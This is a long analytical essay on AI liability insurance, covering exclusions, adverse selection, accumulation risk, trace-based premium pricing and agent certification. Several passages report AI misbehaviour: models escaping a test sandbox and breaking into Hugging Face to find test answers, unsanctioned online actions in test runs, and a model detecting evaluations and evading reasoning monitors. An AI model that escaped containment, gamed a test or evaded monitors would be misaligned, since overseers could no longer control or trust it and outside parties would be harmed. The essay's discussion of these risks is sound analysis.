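No study has tested cyber insurance for adverse selection as thoroughly as Cohen tested car insurance. Losses jumped in 2020, but criminals were attacking uninsured companies more often too, so the jump is not evidence of adverse selection. Comparing insured and uninsured companies would also be misleading, because large companies buy more cover and are more tempting targets, and criminals may prefer victims whose insurers will pay the ransom. Uninsured companies can also often keep an attack secret.

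The price increases of 2021 offer a better opportunity to test for adverse selection. An insurer could check whether customers that dropped or reduced their cover that year had made fewer claims, and had better security, than those that renewed in full. It would have to exclude customers it had turned away, because they did not choose to leave.

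## What the market for AI cover shows so far

AI cover has not yet had a price rise like the one in cyber insurance in 2021, so nobody can check which customers leave when premiums go up. Most of the evidence so far is about sellers: the exclusions they have filed, the policies they offer and the limits they set.

### Exclusions from older policies

The Insurance Services Office published its first exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Its standard wording underpins about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Carrier Management (2026), a trade journal, describes the three forms that interest insurers most:

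- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage caused by a firm's products or finished work.

The broadest form excludes any claim that arises out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include agents, and in July 2026 the office confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

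None of these three forms would affect the bookkeeper whose agent paid disputed invoices, because general liability insurance was of little use for a client's lost money anyway. An exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for professional liability and two other kinds of policy might affect the bookkeeper, because it removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer could invoke it even if the client only alleged that an agent made the payments.

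CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries by April. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings up to the end of July and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

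These figures count filings, not policies. An insurer doesn't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer quoted in the same article expects insurers to adopt them quickly but notes that broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

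Insurers also file exclusions on many subjects other than AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes an analysis of over 40,000 forms filed between January and late April. Exclusions made up 38% of them, twice the share of forms that extended cover. But counting exclusions can miss other limits on AI cover. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing it through changed definitions and application questions.

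The number of exclusions in one widely cited table is a poor measure of how far insurers have retreated from AI risks, because a business usually needs only one policy to cover a given risk. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, adapted the table from work by the broker Aon. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. If exactly one of the eight policies covered each risk, 98 combinations would still offer no cover. Some of the risks aren't covered by any policy in the table, which is more worrying than the number of exclusions.

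### What insurers sell

A few insurers and specialist agencies sell affirmative cover, and they differ in what makes them pay:

| Seller | On sale since | What the policy pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | An AI system performing below an agreed accuracy or error rate |
| AXA XL (an addition to its cyber policy) | October 2024 | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, and breaches of the EU's AI Act |
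| Armilla | April 2025 | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI that arrive during the policy period |
| Cowbell | November 2026 | An "AI Incident", such as an agent acting without a required approval |

Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports that limits on standalone policies start at $2 million and premiums run from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Even the lowest of these limits would cover the bookkeeper's $160,000 loss. The limits are a problem mainly for large companies, which Trout and colleagues expect to need 10 to 100 times as much cover.

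Cowbell's policy covers small and medium-sized American firms for claims by others and for their own losses, including the cost of investigating an incident and the bills from an agent stuck in a loop. In one of the company's examples, which resembles the bookkeeper's case, an agent misreads which payments have approval and pays some invoices twice, and part of the money is lost when a supplier goes into liquidation. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, and the clients sue.

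Bacudo reports that Cowbell assesses how well an applicant monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern them. Customers can connect tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to Cowbell's system to see these risk factors. Beazley also asks applicants structured questions about AI governance. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). If these insurers use what they learn to set prices, careful deployers will have less reason to leave.

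Cowbell sells its policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally frees an insurer from state approval of its prices and wording. It can therefore charge careless firms more, unlike the health insurers in New York and New Jersey that had to charge everyone the same. But if a non-admitted insurer fails, its customers usually can't rely on a state guarantee fund to pay their claims. Rosanes reports that no admitted product replaces the cover that the new exclusions remove. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when the Insurance Services Office excluded cyber losses from general liability policies.

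### A map of threats and products

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, using public material up to May 2026. The threats include prompt injection, deepfake fraud and the failure of a widely used model, and come largely from catalogues kept by the security organisations OWASP and MITRE. The products were 14 policies or additions that cover AI, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions, one of which insurers were only expected to adopt.

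Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, unclear, or not addressed. They used AI models to help find sources and check consistency, but made the decisions themselves. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

The coders counted a threat, such as false outputs, as covered if an insurer's product page named it. If an exclusion applied to anything "arising out of" AI, they counted every threat that those words would capture as excluded. A single press report was not enough to establish cover or exclusion. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that a contract may be narrower than the web page advertising it, so their matrix gives an upper limit on affirmative cover. Some of the 55 threats overlap, so the totals partly reflect how finely the security catalogues divide them.

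The main finding is that sellers specialise. Munich Re concentrates on AI systems that become less accurate over time, Armilla on false outputs and general AI liability, and Coalition on deepfakes. Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC focus on intellectual property and technology errors. Leung and colleagues also discuss three problems at the edge of what insurers can cover:

- Some agents can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with outsiders, which makes them easy to exploit. Leung and colleagues think such agents need better controls before they need insurance.
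- Some companies deliberately exaggerate their use of AI. Insurers have long refused to cover intentional acts.
- Many customers depend on the same few models. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new limit on insurability of the three.

Specialisation could be a form of adverse selection, since insurers sometimes design policies to avoid the perils that worry their riskiest applicants. Insurers could also be specialising in the risks they understand. The matrix has no data on who buys the policies or what they claim, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

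### What buyers and underwriters say

In 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The association represents insurers, who would like to sell such cover, and respondents did not have to commit to buying it.

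The 10% is also a share of the existing premium, whereas models of selection depend on how much a firm will pay above its own expected loss. Suppose the careful bookkeeping firm from the first section, with an expected loss of $500, already pays $10,000 for professional liability insurance. If it will pay exactly 10% more for AI cover, it will pay up to $1,000. That is twice its expected loss, but the firm would still refuse the $3,000 policy based on the average firm's risk. The pool could therefore unravel even if a survey finds strong demand.

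Underwriters made up 94% of the 144 respondents to the Lloyd's Market Association's mid-2025 survey, so it mainly reflects the views of those selling cover. Nearly half of respondents thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, and 86% expected clients to use more AI over the next two to three years. The association warned that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

Trout and colleagues compare the figure of nearly half with Deloitte's finding that only one business in five has a mature model for governing autonomous agents, and conclude that underwriters are probably too optimistic. They concede that insurers may have chosen better clients than average, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. The questions also differed, and a firm could manage a chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing agents. If underwriters are too optimistic, they will set their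 first premiums too low. Careful firms would then have little reason to leave until claims arrive and prices rise.

### Cover for the developers

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic, by comparison, is using its own money to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS reports that both companies have explored setting up captives. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, says insurers do not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models.

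This shortage is poor evidence of adverse selection. OpenAI may know things about its models that insurers do not, but it isn't one of many applicants that insurers can't tell apart. The simpler explanation is that a few companies face claims of billions of dollars, and insurers will not commit that much capital to them.

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that some of their models had left test environments. OpenAI had been testing how well models could hack with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action online in 10 of 122 test runs.

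The Insurance Services Office confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. The exclusions therefore cannot have been a reaction to that news, although CSIS cites them as an example of how insurers have responded to these incidents.

Cyber insurers mostly responded by clarifying their wording, according to a later article in Carrier Management (2026). QBE, for example, says its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions for the failure of a single model or platform that harms many customers at once, and for a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed. The second may describe the bookkeeper's case. In October, the chief executive of Marsh,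 a large insurance broker, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### Is the market unravelling?

If adverse selection is driving the market, riskier deployers should buy more cover than safer ones at the same price. Nobody has tested this, because insurers have not published claims by type of AI customer. Trout and colleagues say demand is strongest among technology suppliers, investor-backed companies, and firms in finance, law and medicine. Some of these firms may have larger losses than average, but an insurer knows which industry a customer is in and can set the premium accordingly. The best-known insured agent, from ElevenLabs, had to pass simulated attacks before it was insured. That is the opposite of what adverse selection predicts, but a single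 customer chosen for publicity is very weak evidence.

Under adverse selection, safer deployers should also drop their cover as prices rise. Most of these policies have existed for less than two years, so few customers have had much chance to leave. The published range of premiums does not show whether prices are rising, because it mixes small firms with large ones and low limits with high ones.

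Insurers' AI exclusions are not evidence that safer customers are leaving, because they apply to careful and careless firms alike and remove cover that most insurers had never charged for.

The theory's third prediction is that insurers will refuse some applicants at any price. Other insurers sell cover for many of the losses that Berkley excludes, so its exclusion may not be such a refusal. Under Hendren's theory, insurers should refuse groups whose members know much more about their risk than insurers can find out. AXA XL's policy fits this best. It covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check how a company governs its own model, while a ChatGPT customer cannot inspect the model it uses.

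ChatGPT's customers share a model, so an insurer worried about accumulation would exclude them. Cowbell, however, accepts small firms that use ChatGPT. If its policy makes money over several years, hidden information was not a severe enough problem to prevent a sale. A loss might only mean that Cowbell charged too little, as many liability insurers did before 1985.

The low limits do not look like screening, because insurers who were screening would also sell full cover at a higher rate. A small firm can probably insure its whole loss already, but no policy on offer would fully cover the largest companies, such as OpenAI.

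### Ignorance on both sides

Insurers may be retreating because nobody, including the buyers, knows the risk. Li, an actuary, points out that the risk from agents is hard to price because they leave sparse records of what they did and may act differently in the same situation. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks.

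CSIS argues that the size of a typical AI loss is unknown, citing examples that range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid after its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. These examples overstate the uncertainty about losses from agents. The settlement was about copyright, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. An insurer would price these risks differently from a bookkeeper's mistaken payment.

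Insurers can also sell cover for risks they know little about. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers were setting remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s, relying on engineers and inspections because they had very few accidents to learn from. But AI changes faster than reactors did. When Trout and colleagues wrote, the length of task that agents could complete was doubling about every four months.

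If neither insurers nor deployers know the risks, cover should become easier to buy as claims records build up. Adverse selection, however, could get worse over the same period, because careful deployers would learn that they are overpaying.

### Many customers, few models

Accumulation risk explains more of what insurers have done than adverse selection does. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 bookkeeping firms at $3,000 each, collecting $3 million a year, and 300 of them use agents built on the same model. If a faulty update causes 30 of those agents to make a $100,000 error each over one weekend, the claims use up the whole year's premiums. If all 300 agents make the error, the insurer owes $30 million. With a sublimit of $10,000 per firm for this kind of failure, it would owe at most $3 million.

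Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together account for over 80% of the market, but they define that market as deployments in one place and as business purchases of access to models in another. The difference matters if a few large companies do most of the buying, because one provider's failure might then affect fewer policyholders than the figure suggests.

Model providers are only one source of accumulation:

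- Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that agents run on.
- One popular application can expose all its users. Researchers found a flaw affecting every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer data.
- Agents from different companies may set one another off, as automated traders have done in financial markets.

The danger is lower because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Trout and colleagues also say that none of the attacks that could spread across many agents has yet caused a major loss.

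Insurers' choices closely fit a concern about accumulation. They keep limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and some exclude failures at the model provider while still covering a deployer's own mistakes. Accumulation also explains why the largest companies have the most trouble getting enough cover. It is a less convincing reason to exclude every AI-related claim from a contractor's policy, since most such claims would have nothing to do with a widespread failure.

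Excluding failures of the underlying model could cause adverse selection. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions that would remove cover for both false outputs and outages. Once a careful deployer has fixed its permissions and settings, most of its remaining losses may come from the model, and the policy would not cover those. A careless deployer would get much more from the same policy. Both would also need good logs to show whether the model or their own settings caused a loss.

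### Unsettled law

If a court ruling made deployers liable for more of their agents' errors, claims against all deployers would rise at once. Testudo, which sells AI cover, counted a 978% increase in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, including 137% in the last year. A lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes told Carrier Management that there is no leading case yet on how courts will read the new exclusions.

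Most AI lawsuits so far concern intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or what companies tell their investors, so insurers can learn little from them about agents that pay the wrong invoice. But these lawsuits may explain the AI exclusions in general liability policies. One of the standard exclusion forms removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which is where claims over defamatory or copied content would fall. An insurer that mainly feared hidden differences among its customers would have little reason to single out that part of the policy.

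Legal uncertainty on its own is a weaker explanation for the low limits, because insurers sell much higher limits in other lines where courts can also surprise them.

The four explanations can all be true. On present evidence, accumulation best explains the low limits, while unpriced risk and unsettled law best explain the exclusions in older policies. Deployers have information that insurers lack, so adverse selection could be adding to insurers' retreat, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

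### The data that would decide

The explanations differ on who should have the most trouble buying cover and what would help:

| Cause of the retreat | Who would struggle most to buy cover | What should make cover easier to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Deployers whose safeguards insurers cannot check | Better inspection |
| Ignorance on both sides | Deployers of new kinds of agent, careful or not | Longer claims records |
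| Accumulation | Deployers that depend on the most popular models | More variety in models, or government reinsurance |
| Unsettled law | Deployers in states or industries with few court decisions | Leading court rulings |

Trout and colleagues want insurance regulators to collect the number of AI policies, the premiums paid and the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums). American regulators already collect similar figures for cyber insurance. The AI figures would show whether the market is growing and profitable, but market-wide totals could hide adverse selection.

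Suppose 1,000 firms pay $3,000 each and have an average expected loss of $2,000, for a loss ratio of 67%. The insurer raises the price to $3,600, and 300 firms with an average expected loss of $1,000 leave. The other 700 pay $2.52 million in total and have expected losses of $1.7 million, so the loss ratio is still 67%. If the firms that left had also averaged $2,000 in expected losses, the ratio would have fallen to 56%.

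Insurers should therefore report loss ratios separately for new customers, renewing customers and those about to leave, and by the limit each firm chose. They should also record which model each customer uses, so that researchers can distinguish losses caused by a fault in a shared model from losses caused by careless customers. One insurer would still have too few claims to reveal a pattern. If a costly error averages $100,000, the 300 firms that left would have had about three such errors a year, compared with six for 300 average firms. Chance could easily produce that gap, so insurers would have to pool several years of records.

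An insurer could test for adverse selection before any claims come in. It could offer firms the same price and inspect their agents only afterwards, including the agents of firms that declined. If the firms that declined had better safeguards than those that accepted, that would be direct evidence of adverse selection.

The new exclusions also create a natural experiment. Firms renew their policies in different months, so some will lose silent cover earlier than similar firms that use the same agents. Researchers could check which of the affected firms then buy affirmative cover, and whether the buyers had more errors and near misses beforehand than the firms that go without it.

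## Tests of whether insurers can measure an agent's risk

An insurer that could measure each agent's risk accurately, and keep the measurement up to date, would face little adverse selection. Researchers and insurers are trying to do this by studying an agent's past behavior and by testing the agent before selling a policy.

### Pricing from an agent's records

An AI agent usually leaves a log of the tools it used and the messages it sent, which researchers call a trace. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using traces to set premiums one task at a time. The same command could be harmless on a test copy and ruinous on a bank's live records, so they combine the trace with facts about the customer and the terms of the policy. Their method has five steps:

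1. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. It rates each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The first rating multiplies a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that is completely reversible scores zero. By default, the rating for being hard to undo is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.
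3. It combines the scores into one figure for the whole task, R, with 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the most dangerous ones.
4. It converts R into a probability of failure, using a formula that insurers can adjust for each kind of work.
5. It multiplies that probability by what the insurer would owe.

The expected claim is then

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

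Here p is the probability of failure, v is how clearly the log ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, and C is the policy limit.

In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a program and then updates a company's live database. It takes ten actions, eight of which only read or check things and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and updating the live records without a trial run scores 0.621. The average is 0.070, so:

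R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) = 0.221

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. The premium is $12,324 because it also includes a 5% loading, a charge for the chance of an unusually large loss, and $50 for administration. Almost all of the risk comes from one action, which an insurer could not have identified from the company's revenue or industry.

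### How well the method worked

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer. The average value of exposed assets ranged from $2,000 for customers who mostly looked things up to $250,000 for those running financial operations. When every customer paid the same price, the premium missed the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from traces cut the error to $569.

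Under the single price, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial deployments received a subsidy of up to $55,000. When customers could leave in the simulation, the low-risk ones did, and the price rose towards the cost of covering financial deployments, but pricing from traces prevented this.

But the customers were simulated and rules determined their losses, which made pricing much easier than it would be for real agents. For each task, the simulation drew a true probability of failure, then created the agent's actions by adding a little random noise to it. A method that reads the actions can therefore recover the probability almost directly. The simulated amounts are also implausibly large for everyday work. The bookkeeping firm in the first section paid $3,000 to insure a whole year of 10,000 payments, far less than the simulated overcharge on a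 single task.

A bigger problem for the study of adverse selection is that the test compares trace-based pricing with a single price for all customers. Any insurer can find out whether a customer uses agents to run financial operations or to look up documents, and would charge different prices for the two without reading a log. Xu and colleagues report that pricing by type of customer and task also reduced the error, though by less than traces did. Traces help against adverse selection only if they reveal differences in risk among customers who otherwise look alike.

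According to a mathematical result in the paper, better information reduces the average squared pricing error by the variance in expected loss among customers who would otherwise pay the same price. Suppose half the bookkeeping firms have an expected loss of $500 and half $3,500. A single price of $2,000 is wrong by $1,500 for every firm, and a perfect reading of their traces would remove the whole error. If the two figures were $1,250 and $2,750, there would be less error to remove and the difference would be harder to detect. The paper's formula would then require about 16 times as many records to guarantee an improvement.

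That number also grows with the variety of things an agent can do. Xu and colleagues therefore think insurers can price an agent from its traces only if the agent has a defined job and limited permissions. They would not use the method for an agent that sets its own goals.

Another test used 5,000 records of real coding agents to check whether the score predicted which tasks would fail. The measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score's AUC was 0.637, so it ranked the successful task as riskier in more than a third of such pairs.

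Two models trained on the records did only slightly better. One based on which tools the agent used scored 0.658, and one that also included their order scored 0.676. The sequence of tools may not be a strong predictor of whether a task will fail.

Failure also differs from an insured loss, since most failed coding tasks waste time but harm nobody. In customer service, an agent may fail because it does too little, so a trace with few risky actions can be a sign of failure. An insurer would have to refit the formula for each kind of work, but it has almost no claims data to do so.

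An expert reviewed 300 of the labels that the rules had produced for real coding records and accepted 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this result supports the labels but not the dollar amounts.

Even accurate premiums, with a modest charge for extreme losses, covered the simulated insurer's claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of periods. A charge more than three times as large raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance, so these figures overstate the danger to a real insurer.

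### A simulation of 300 firms

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of 300 firms with and without AI insurance. A language model made each firm's decisions about adopting AI and buying cover. AI agents carried out about 68,000 office tasks, such as editing documents and cleaning up files, and rules converted their mistakes into losses.

After 300 simulated days, 84.38% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 74.97% when it was not. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without it. Each figure is an average of three runs, so there were 4 bankruptcies in total with insurance and 13 without it.

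Yuan and colleagues held adverse selection and moral hazard constant, so their results are evidence about what insurance might do if the market works, but not about whether the market will unravel. To study selection, they would need to give some firms better safeguards that insurers could not see, then track which firms dropped their cover as premiums changed.

### Certifying an agent

A firm buying its first agent has no history of traces for an insurer to price from, but the insurer can test the agent instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly with $15 million from investors, planned to provide insurance, audits and certification together (Fortune, 2025). Its certificate, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

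Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The underwriting company's staff look for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and help fix them. They then test the agent for invented facts, prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

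Schellman was the first authorised auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that auditors must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for the underwriting company, compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and frameworks. AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that requires agents to reach set scores. They liken this to measuring a car's stopping distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark.

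Thousands of tests are too few to measure the risk of a rare error directly. An insurer would need to see about 1.5 million test payments without a costly error to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate was no higher than the bookkeepers' rate of one in 500,000. After 3,000 such payments, it could rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. Hostile prompts can reveal weaknesses much faster than ordinary payments, but insurers don't yet know how closely results from these prompts predict claims.

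A certificate may also reveal little about the deployer. If a bookkeeper buys a certified agent, the insurer still does not know whether anyone checks the payments.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that the applicant chooses which agent to certify and can define it narrowly enough to leave out tools that customers use. The applicant also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The underwriting company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

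The company's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This argument is stronger the more of each claim the company pays. If other insurers bear most of the losses, the company could gain more from selling another certificate than it would lose on claims. Lenient certification could also defeat its own purpose, because a few risky firms in the certified pool can drive out the safest ones, as the earlier example of a faulty audit showed.

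### When certification attracts the wrong firms

Certificates can even be a sign of higher risk, as online trust seals were. In the 2000s, organisations such as TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor to check whether the sites deserved them. SiteAdvisor gave a different email address to each online form to see which sites led to junk mail. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

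A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal failed this test. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular sites and found that 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal.

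Edelman blames TRUSTe's lax standards. Several of its rules only repeated what the law or credit card companies already required, and its income came from the sites it certified. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints and required no site to change its practices in response. Untrustworthy sites could therefore easily get a seal that some visitors believed.

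TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. But rejecting some applicants doesn't ensure that certified sites are more trustworthy than others if many bad sites apply. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants are untrustworthy, and the certifier rejects 5 of them along with 7 trustworthy ones. Then 5 of the 88 certified sites, or 5.7%, are untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% found among sites without the seal.

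A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, the seal would have misled visitors who took it as a general sign of safety.

BBBOnline, a seal that competed with TRUSTe's and had somewhat stricter requirements, appeared to identify better sites, though its value was limited. This suggests certification can work if the checks are strict enough. AIUC-1's checks seem much stricter than TRUSTe's, and an insurer that relies on a bad certificate eventually has to pay claims. Researchers could find out whether AIUC-1 identifies safer agents by giving certified and uncertified agents the same tests, preferably without telling either group's developers in advance.

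### Why measurements go out of date

A measurement of an agent's risk may not stay accurate for a policy's full term. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold during a one-year policy and by almost 80% between quarterly tests.

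Longer tasks do not always mean larger losses. A bookkeeper who switches to a better model but still uses it only to pay bills may have fewer claims. Trout and colleagues estimate that, between 2023 and 2025, recorded incidents doubled each year while use of AI grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. They caution that the data are noisy and combine many kinds of harm, and they think the worst losses are getting larger. An insurer that relies on an old measurement could therefore charge too much for routine errors and too little for rare disasters.

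Model providers can change many agents at once. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A quarterly test could have missed this. A change like this creates accumulation risk, but it gives neither side an information advantage, because deployers would be as surprised as their insurers.

Adverse selection is more likely when the deployer is the one who makes a change after the test. A bookkeeping firm that stops reviewing its agent's payments in March may keep paying the premium set after a January test until its policy renews.

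### Agents that recognise tests

An agent may also behave better in a test than at work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose the bookkeepers' agent makes five times as many costly errors in ordinary use as in tests. The insurer would estimate a typical firm's expected loss at $2,000 when it was really $10,000, and would undercharge everyone who used the agent. At first this would be a pricing mistake rather than adverse selection, because the deployers would not know about the higher error rate either. But they would see the near misses in their own logs, and the firms with the most near misses would have the best reason to buy insurance.

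Deployers could also learn to improve their scores without becoming safer. In the database example, the agent ran a harmless check after it had changed the live records. This lowered the estimated probability of failure from 22.6% to 22.1%, because it reduced the average score per action. If the agent had read another 90 files, the estimate would have fallen to about 18%, though the risk to the database would have been the same. Insurers could correct this flaw by scoring dangerous actions separately, but deployers would still have a reason to look for others.

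### Keeping the measurement current

Insurers could respond by monitoring agents throughout the policy. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to start with frequent, labor-intensive tests, then get data automatically from cloud companies and model providers. Continuous monitoring would reveal changes in permissions, and observing only ordinary work makes it harder for an agent to tell when it is being tested. However, logs contain clients' confidential information, and safe deployers may refuse to share them, much as many safe drivers refused monitoring devices in their cars.

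Monitoring would also let an insurer step in before a loss. In a test on 1,000 real coding records, Xu and colleagues used their score to choose 18.8% of tasks for review or other controls. They estimated that these measures would cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The estimate again depends on their assumptions about the size of the losses and how many of them a review would prevent.

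Usage data from model providers would only help insurers track how much an agent is used. If a bookkeeping firm tripled its number of payments, its expected loss would rise from $2,000 to $6,000, and an insurer charging per payment could raise the premium automatically. But the insurer couldn't tell from the number of payments whether anyone reviews them. One provider's figures may also be incomplete, since many developers keep a backup with another provider. The provider also has a stake in the data, because the same data might help decide whether its model or the deployer caused a loss.

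Evaluators who work inside AI companies could help with models that recognise tests. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These evaluators may learn things about a model that outside testers cannot, which would help insurers estimate accumulation risk. But they do not inspect the bookkeepers who use the model, so they cannot tell an insurer which bookkeepers are careful.

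Insurers could also wait until after a loss to check some facts. Trout and colleagues suggest making compliance with a standard a condition of cover, so that an insurer could refuse a claim if the deployer had removed its safeguards. This would discourage careless firms from posing as careful ones without requiring the insurer to inspect every firm. But the person the agent harmed might then go unpaid, especially if the deployer was judgment-proof.

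### When the insurer knows more

If insurers collected logs and claims from thousands of deployers, they might know more about a firm's risk than the firm did. Suppose half the bookkeeping firms have an expected loss of $500 and half $3,500, and one insurer can tell the two groups apart. Every firm, however, believes its own expected loss is $2,000 and will pay up to 50% more than that for insurance.

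Ignoring loading, this insurer could charge the safer firms $3,000 and make $2,500 on each. It would have to charge the riskier firms at least $3,500, which they would think too much and refuse. Only the safer firms would be insured, which is the opposite of ordinary adverse selection, and the riskier firms' clients would have less protection.

Competition might not fix this. If a rival that could not measure risk offered everyone cover for $2,400, the informed insurer could offer the safer firms $2,300 and keep them. The rival would insure only the riskier firms and lose $1,100 on each. It would suffer adverse selection even though no deployer had private information.

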